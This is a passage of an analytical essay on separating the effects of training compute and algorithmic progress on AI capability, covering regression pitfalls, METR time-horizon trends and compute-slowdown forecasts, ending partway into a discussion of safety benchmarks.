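The obvious remedy is to put both variables in the regression. This removes the bias if the formula is right, but the estimates become imprecise when compute and date are closely related, a problem called collinearity. The only evidence about β then comes from models that had unusually much or little compute for their date. Compared with a data set in which compute and date are unrelated, the variance of the estimated β is larger by the variance inflation factor,

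1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between log compute and date. At r = 0.7 the factor is about 2. At r = 0.9 it is 5.3, so 100 models determine the slope only as precisely as 19 would without collinearity. At r = 0.99 it is 50.

Efficiency gains are even less certain, because they depend on the ratio of the two coefficients. A year of progress is worth γ points, and so is multiplying compute by 10^(γ/β). With β = 5 and γ = 6, this is 10^1.2, or about 16-fold a year. If every model lay exactly on the 4.1-fold trend, all the combinations in this table would fit the scores equally well:

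| β (points per tenfold increase in compute) | γ (points per year) | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2-fold |
| 8 | 4.2 | 3.3-fold |
| 5 | 6.0 | 16-fold |
| 3 | 7.2 | 260-fold |

Real models deviate from the trend, which rules out some of these combinations, but some of the apparent deviation is error in the compute estimates. Random errors flatten the slope on compute. Controlling for release date makes this flattening much worse, because it removes most of the real variation in compute and none of the error.

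Suppose true log compute has an SD of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with date, and the estimates have an error SD of 0.3, about what Epoch's "confident" label implies. If the regression omits date, the errors reduce the slope to 92% of what it would be without them. If it includes date, the variance in true log compute that date doesn't explain is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the estimated β is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.09), or 68%, of the true one. The date coefficient absorbs the difference. In the example, β falls from 5 to 3.4, γ rises from 6 to 7.0, and the apparent efficiency gain rises from 16-fold to about 115-fold a year. Controlling for date can therefore replace an overestimate of the effect of compute with an overestimate of algorithmic progress.

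### Capability scores from 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried several ways of separating the effect of compute from that of release date. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a measure that covers many years, because models soon get close to 100% on any one benchmark. To do this they used the item response formula, treating each whole benchmark as a single question. The fit uses no information about compute or dates, so it can't create a trend with either. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

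The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach on a different scale. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, so current values may not exactly match those in the 2025 paper.

To measure algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues wrote a model's capability, c, as

c = k ln F + b,

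where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k in three ways. The simplest was to fit a line to all models with a compute estimate and ignore the date, which they expected to make k too high. Their main method used three Llama families of four models each. Within a family, methods and date hardly vary, so the slope shouldn't include algorithmic progress. The third was a regression on log compute and date together.

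The table compares the results. The compute column shows k times ln 4.2, assuming compute grows 4.2-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for leading models. The value of k in the last row is calculated from the other published figures.

| Method | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Efficiency gain per year (interval or range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, date ignored | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
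| Within Llama families | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| All models, date included | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

In every row, the two gains add up to between 0.53 and 0.55 units a year, which matches the measured improvement of the best models. The data determine the total quite well but not compute's share of it, which is about 60% in the first row and a third in the last.

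Ho and colleagues warn that the regression in the last row can't reliably separate compute from algorithmic improvements, because the two are closely correlated. They use it as a check on the within-family result. The regression's interval of 7 to 40 is narrower than the range of 1 to 50 in the row above, but it doesn't account for errors in the compute estimates, which probably make the regression's estimate too high.

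The within-family method avoids the collinearity but depends on only 12 models from one developer. Estimated efficiency gains are about fivefold a year from the Llama 1 family and fourfold from Llama 2. The estimate from Llama 3.1 is 20-fold, because its capability rose less with compute. Ho and colleagues don't know why, and they trust that estimate less. The Llama 2 models were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so their slope measures the effect of model size alone and may understate the gain from increasing size and data together.

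Comparing individual models is even less reliable. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that reached the same narrow band of capability with less compute, and found efficiency gains of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, depending on the band. They note that such comparisons can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, if extended over a year.

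A similar problem may affect a much higher estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits lines through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a capability level used more compute than necessary, later models that reach it with less will make progress look rapid.

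### Differences between developers in the same year

Using the date to represent algorithmic progress assumes that everyone's methods are equally good at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what happens if they aren't. His example uses the amount of training data, but the argument is the same for compute. If x is the logarithm of data and ε is how good a developer's methods are for the year, then in a large sample

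estimated β = β × [1 + cov(x, ε) / var(x given date)].

The bias can go in either direction. Developers with the most data may also have the best methods, so the regression would exaggerate the effect of data and understate algorithmic progress. A developer with excellent methods may also lead the field without using much data, which would bias the regression the other way. Collinearity makes both biases larger because their denominator is the variation in x that remains after accounting for date.

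Whitfill simulated this with the real dates and data sizes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and methods reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These figures depend on how much variation in methods he assumed, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

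There is some evidence that the bias is real. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods don't change, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04 from published models. Taken at face value, this gap would mean the study overstated algorithmic progress roughly ninefold. But Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the estimates could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of its models. He suggests running experiments, or finding something that changes a developer's compute without affecting the quality of its methods, such as, perhaps, an unexpected chip shortage.

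### Adding effects for periods and developers

Mertens and colleagues deal with part of Whitfill's problem by fitting the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro to log compute, with a separate constant for each major developer and each of three release periods. The developer constants keep a company whose models all do well for their compute from distorting the slope, but they don't help if a company saves its best methods for its largest runs.

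Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), the log-odds at fixed compute rose by 0.69. Dividing by the compute slope of 0.79 gives 0.88 orders of magnitude, or a 7.5-fold efficiency gain shared by the whole field. This is roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart. However, the constant for the middle period is 0.70, about the same as for the last, so nearly all of the measured progress came between the first and middle periods.

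The result also varies widely between groups of models. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median compute. In the lower half, the compute slope is 1.10 and the period effect is 0.26, which gives an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold. In the upper half, they are 0.47 and 0.80, which gives a gain of about 50-fold. New methods may have helped large models more. But the gain depends on the ratio of the period effect to the compute slope, so a low slope raises it even when progress is no faster. The estimates are also imprecise because each half has only 61 models.

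Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compare the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5, which was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute. GPT-4.5's score was 2.5 higher in log-odds. In the regression, compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3. These contributions add up to more than the observed difference because GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower, relative to the regression's prediction, than Llama 2 70B did.

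The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and the researchers say such estimates are substantially uncertain. When they excluded models with estimates from the same source, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model in the last period, and compute's contribution fell to 1.5 but was still the largest.

### When better methods need more compute

The methods above mostly assume that a new technique reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from a modern model, they found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and that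 together the innovations had improved it by less than a factor of ten.

They then compared the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, across a range of sizes. The part of the loss that training can reduce fell with training compute C as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

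Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 comes from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' recommended balance of model size and data with the Chinchilla paper's. Everything else they counted contributes a combined factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the two changes whose value depends on compute.

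If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an efficiency gain per year partly measures how fast developers scale up. Even if nobody had improved on the transformer after 2017, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing as developers trained larger models each year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as compute increases, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so by that comparison there is no yearly progress.

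Compute and methods then don't have separate effects that add up to the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both start at 1, capability is 1. Raising A to 10 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from the better methods. Raising T to 10 multiplies capability by 10, and raising both multiplies it by 100. Nobody could say what share of that hundredfold increase is due to methods alone.

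*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive, which seems too strong. By the 6ND formula, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 65,000 times that compute. Narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% lowers the total from 3,360 to 485, and widening it by 25% raises the total to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data. The transformer's advantage clearly grew within the range they tested, but its size at 10^22 FLOP is much less certain.

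Mertens and colleagues looked for a related effect in released models by letting the compute slope differ between periods. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the slope could have fallen by a third or risen by more than 80%. This is weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues, partly because the models Mertens and colleagues studied date from 2022 onwards, long after the switch to transformers.

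### Giving every model the same preparation

Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from training models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models, which are pretrained but not tuned further. In late 2023, developers began to report adding instructions and question-answer examples to the pretraining data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. This differs from training on leaked test questions, because a model that has seen many multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice exam even if every question is new.

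They fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the accuracy from guessing, c is the log compute at which scores begin to rise above it, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. At equal compute, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

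The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. On MMLU the lead fell from 7 points to −0.5, which was not significantly different from zero.

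R² was above 0.9 for every fit, before and after fine-tuning, so the quality of the first fit did not indicate that anything was missing. N predicted the scores well because developers changed their data at about that time. A high R² shows that the variables predict the scores, but not whether a given variable affects them or is only correlated with something that does.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar gap when they divided the models by training language instead of release date. Models trained on both English and Chinese outscored the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this difference also vanished after fine-tuning.

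Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models gave them a lead over the other older models similar to the newer models' lead, and fine-tuning all the models removed it. The second changed the format of the questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when testers took each model's answer to be the continuation of the question to which it assigned the highest probability. They gained one when the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, and lost their advantage on MMLU when its questions were presented without lettered options.

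Fine-tuning also changed how scores related to compute. Among the older models, MMLU scores originally began to rise above guessing at about 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and R² for a straight line against log compute increased from 0.63 to 0.95. Some of the apparent effect of compute on the original scores therefore arose because only larger models had learned to handle the test format without fine-tuning.

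The method needs suitable training material for every benchmark, and enough of it that further practice would make no difference. Harder tests may not have met this condition. Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5, and the remaining lead was statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant, though it may still have been above zero.

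Newer models may also have improved even when they match older ones in performance and training compute. Their developers often train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla paper recommends, to make it cheaper to use. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B with similar training compute and about a ninth of the parameters. A measure that counts only training compute doesn't capture the lower cost of using the smaller model.

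### Where the accounts conflict

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. MMLU and GSM8K show almost no progress after equal preparation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1-fold a year for 2012–2023, Mertens and colleagues about 3.5-fold, and the regression by Ho and colleagues gives 20-fold, while MIRI's estimate reaches as high as 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates that agree much more closely, at about three- to fourfold a year, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

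The sharpest disagreement is over whether newer methods make models more capable or mostly prepare them for tests. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of test preparation by comparing benchmarks whose scores developers report with benchmarks whose scores they don't. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference wasn't significant. But practice with a general format, such as multiple choice, could raise scores on both groups, so this comparison would miss much of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. However, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same preparation, the newer models' lead shrank by only a fifth on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark Mertens and colleagues used. Practice for the test probably explains part of the progress the other studies measured, and more of it on some benchmarks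 than on others.

The studies also disagree about the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, while the main estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that compute provided a little under half of the yearly improvement. The choice of models explains some of this difference. Mertens and colleagues start from Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available and had an estimated 26 times as much compute. Starting from GPT-4 would have reduced the growth in compute from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten, compute accounted for less of the frontier progress but remained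 the largest factor.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the more basic objection that there may be no single efficiency gain per year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could change k as well as b, but they had too few frontier models at different scales to test this.

An experiment could separate the effects of compute and training recipe by training models with an old and a new recipe, each at low compute and at ten times as much, and preparing them all the same way for the test. Suppose models trained with the old recipe score 30% at low compute and 35% at high compute, and those trained with the new one score 36% and 47%. The extra compute then adds 5 points with the old recipe and 11 with the new one, and the new recipe adds 6 points at low compute and 12 at high compute. Released models can't provide this comparison, because hardly anyone uses an outdated recipe with modern amounts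 of compute. The transformer and LSTM runs have the right design, but they were small and measured loss instead of benchmark scores.

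## How AI time horizons relate to training compute

Forecasts of AI progress often start from the time horizon, which measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Time horizons and training compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. If horizons grow mainly because compute does, slower compute growth could delay the predicted AI systems by years.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful completion times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic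 curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(log Y − log T))),

where P is the chance of success on a task of length T, d is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and Y is the 50% time horizon. When T equals Y, P is 50%. This is the item response formula with log T as the difficulty and log Y as the ability. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

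### Horizon against compute for released models

METR plotted AI time horizons against release date. In 2025, a LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted them against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute instead. On logarithmic axes, the fitted line had a slope of 0.694, so models with ten times the compute had horizons about five times as long (10^0.694 ≈ 5). The R² was 0.73, but release date gave a better fit, which the author had not expected.

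It makes sense that release date fits better than compute, because it reflects both growth in compute and improvements in method, and because release dates are known exactly while many compute figures are estimates. The slope can also be estimated from overall growth rates, without looking at individual models. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold (0.52 orders of magnitude) a year. Compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold (0.70 orders of magnitude) a year. Dividing 0.52 by 0.70 gives a slope of 0.74, close to the post's 0.694.

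The "kind of" in the title refers to algorithmic progress. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon, and the author says the data can't separate the effects of compute and better methods. This is the omitted-variable bias described earlier. The author later fitted a line to just four GPT models. The fit was much closer, and the slope of 0.509 means that ten times the compute went with 3.2 times the horizon. Using one developer removes some of the differences between models, but OpenAI's methods also improved from one GPT model to the next, and four points can easily lie near a line by chance. Commenters pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, were above the GPT line.

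The author then extended the first line a long way to estimate the compute needed to train a "weak" superintelligence, defined as an AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 100 years. The estimate was around 10^35 FLOP, while half a million of Nvidia's GB300 chips running for a year would supply at most about 10^31. The author concluded that training such a system would be impossible without a breakthrough in software or hardware.

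That extrapolation is very sensitive to the slope, because 10^35 FLOP is almost five billion times the estimated compute of GPT-4. The author's figures imply a horizon of about 7.5 minutes at 10^25 FLOP. A hundred years is about seven million times longer, or 6.85 orders of magnitude. With a slope of 0.694, reaching it takes 6.85/0.694 = 9.9 more orders of magnitude of compute, which gives the author's 10^35 FLOP. With the GPT slope of 0.509 and the same starting point, it takes 13.5 more, or about 10^38.5 FLOP, which is about 4,000 times as much compute.

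The estimates also depend on whether a year means calendar time or working time. A commenter noted that a 24-hour task takes a person three working days, so long horizons shouldn't be read as calendar time. The author seems to have used 24-hour days. If a year is instead 2,000 working hours, the first line reaches 100 years with about an eighth as much compute.

The relationship between time horizons and training compute holds only while methods keep improving in step with compute. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth therefore needs an explanation of where better methods come from.

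### A model in which better methods also come from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide one. (Whitfill also wrote the note on selection bias discussed in the previous section, and Becker works at METR.) Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A represents the quality of the methods. Doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, borrowed from the economics of innovation, describes how methods improve:

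growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^φ.

E is the compute that developers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and φ is how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that the supply of compute for experiments limits progress, not the supply of people or of AI systems doing the same work.

The derivation takes three steps. Write g for a growth rate, so that g_C is the growth rate of training compute. The first equation implies

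g_Y = s × (g_C + g_A),

where s is the elasticity, or the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. On a chart with logarithmic axes, it is the slope of horizon against compute for models built with the same methods.

The second step uses the equation for A. If E^λ grows faster than A^φ, methods improve at an increasing rate until A^φ catches up. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The two therefore end up growing at the same rate, which means λg_E = φg_A, or

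g_A = (λ/φ) × g_E.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes only months while compute is growing as fast as it has been.

Finally, suppose developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then C and E both grow at the rate g of total research and development compute, and

g_Y = s × (1 + λ/φ) × g.

AI time horizons and training compute have each grown exponentially at a steady rate, so the relationship between them must have been a power law. If that power law continues to hold, the growth rate of horizons will stay proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a seven-month horizon doubling time to 14 months.

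Adding researchers to the second equation changes this only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Why two steady trends can't identify the cause

OpenAI's training compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, but this history doesn't test the derivation that uses it. Because they share a trend, compute and horizon would fall on a straight line even if a third factor caused the growth in horizons.

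A formula based on the number of staff, for example, can describe past growth in time horizons as well as one based on compute. If horizons grow 3.3-fold a year while staff grows 1.6-fold, the horizon is proportional to the number of staff raised to the power 2.5. The two formulas give different predictions only if compute's growth rate changes relative to that of staff. If compute growth halved while hiring continued as before, the compute formula would predict that horizons double every 14 months, while the staff formula would still predict a doubling every seven months.

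There was no slowdown of this kind from 2019 to 2025, so more years of the same two trends wouldn't help. Useful evidence has to come from a break in one of the trends, or from models released around the same time but trained with different amounts of compute.

### The test within two model families

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, families whose members vary in compute but share nearly the same methods. If their model is right, log horizon should rise in a straight line with log training compute within each family, and the slope should be the same in both. They fitted

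log horizon = constant + s × log compute,

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark but a single slope for all 30 data points. After allowing for the constants, the shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation in log horizon.

The points levelled off slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text. The Chinchilla law recommends far less text for the smallest model. A larger model trained on less text could have reached the same loss with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach its loss. With the constants in the Chinchilla paper, this roughly halves the compute for the 8-billion-parameter model, but lowers it by only about 3% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's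 point moves left, which straightens the line and raises R² to 0.949.

This is much better evidence about the effect of compute than the regression in the LessWrong post. As in the within-family estimate by Ho and colleagues, improvements over the years can't explain the slope. The separate constants also remove any overall advantage of one family over the other. The compute figures are reliable because both developers published parameter and token counts.

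The estimated elasticity is about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon, compared with about five times in the pooled regression. Omitted-variable bias would produce a difference in this direction, though some of the difference may come from the adjustment to compute.

Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes and Qwen 2.5 in seven, so the 30 points probably represent only ten models, most of them counted several times with different benchmarks. The points are therefore not independent, since a Qwen model that is unusually good for its size will tend to be above the line on every benchmark. The claim that the slope is the same whatever the methods is based on an even smaller sample, because there are only two sets of methods to compare. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the evidence as decisive, partly because it comes from only two model families.

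Most of the horizons were also estimated indirectly. Only the Llama models were tested on METR's own tasks, and less carefully than in METR's usual tests. The Qwen horizons were converted from scores on other benchmarks. They therefore show that benchmark scores rise regularly with compute, but any conclusion about long tasks depends on the conversion.

The line also seems to bend. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity vary with compute, they found that it fell as compute grew. The curved fit raised R² from 0.949 to 0.972, explaining almost half of the variation that the straight line had left unexplained. Even a small bend matters when a forecast goes far beyond the data.

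Measuring task difficulty by human time may itself bend the trend between horizon and compute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A little extra compute can lengthen a model's horizon a lot in the flat range, so a slope measured there would overstate the gains from compute on longer tasks.

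The elasticity also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose horizons grow 3.3-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.454, A × C must grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold. If training compute grows 4.1-fold, methods account for the remaining 3.3-fold or so. Whitfill and colleagues calculate about 3.5-fold a year, close to several estimates in the previous section. But their 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the result does little to settle the disagreement among those estimates.

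### The forecast for month-long tasks

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years to 2030, they used press reports of the company's spending projections and assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate. Under these projections, compute growth stays near its past pace until around 2028 and then slows. To forecast growth in time horizons, they multiplied each future growth rate of compute by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

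If the old trend in horizons continued, AI would succeed half the time at one-month tasks in 2029. The compute slowdown moves that date to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. Allowing for a falling elasticity lengthens the delays further. AI would then reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years later than on the old trend, compared with two years later in the main forecast.

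All of this assumes no software-only singularity, a scenario in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. The second equation rules this out by construction, because extra research labour has no effect in that equation, even if AI supplies it. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until such an acceleration begins.

### Horizons in 2026

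AI time horizons have grown much faster than the 2019–2025 trend. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours and put the 80th percentile at 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By April, the longest horizon was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress.

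*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements of AI time horizons. In the new results, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have time horizons of about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

Models have therefore reached one-week tasks years earlier than Whitfill and colleagues forecast. A month of work, or about 167 hours, is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week. If the recent pace continues, models will reach it around mid-2027, before the projected compute slowdown begins. The 2033 and 2029 dates now both look much too late.

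The faster growth is also hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows tenfold a year. Since OpenAI's compute and horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate, a fixed ratio would require compute to grow close to tenfold a year as well. Whitfill and colleagues had projected no such acceleration from OpenAI's spending plans.

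Reinforcement learning may explain part of the change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. By that account, developers made unusually large gains from a kind of training that still used little compute, and growth should eventually return to roughly the older pace. The November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

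Another possible explanation is AI's own contribution to research, which bears directly on the forecast's condition. METR assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026 and judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, so this is still far from a software-only singularity. But it suggests that research labour does affect progress, contrary to the second equation. The assessment covers only one company and didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments, so it doesn't refute the model outright.

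None of this evidence tests what would happen if compute growth slowed. Time horizons could be growing faster for other reasons, and their growth could still slow considerably if compute growth did. The early arrival of one-week tasks is evidence against the forecast dates and the fixed ratio, but much weaker evidence against the idea that compute matters.

### How far to trust the recent horizons

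The time horizons of recent models are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its website. The November update added longer tasks, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates.

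Growth rates are more reliable than individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the recent pace this would move the projected date when AI can do one-month tasks by about four months. It would also leave the slope against compute unchanged, because every horizon would shift by the same factor. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

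Horizons on METR's tasks also exceed those on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, all at 80% reliability. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if the gap stayed constant, real work would be 18 months behind the benchmark at the recent doubling rate and almost three years behind at the older one. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the elasticity for real work is lower than the one Whitfill and colleagues estimated from benchmarks, and extra compute would shorten the wait for month-long projects by less than their model implies.

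## Few models, related models and wide ranges

Many published correlations with compute are based on a few dozen models or fewer, and several of those models usually share a developer, training data or a base model. Research on AI safety benchmarks includes a prominent example.

### Safety benchmarks and compute

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether benchmarks said to measure a model's safety actually measure its capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

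They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and an SD of 1. Then they found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where z is a model's rescaled result on each benchmark and the squares of the weights w add up to 1. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the results. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

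Next they calculated the Spearman correlation of each safety benchmark with the capability score and with training compute. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 models, either from published estimates or from 6ND. The table shows selected results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
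|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
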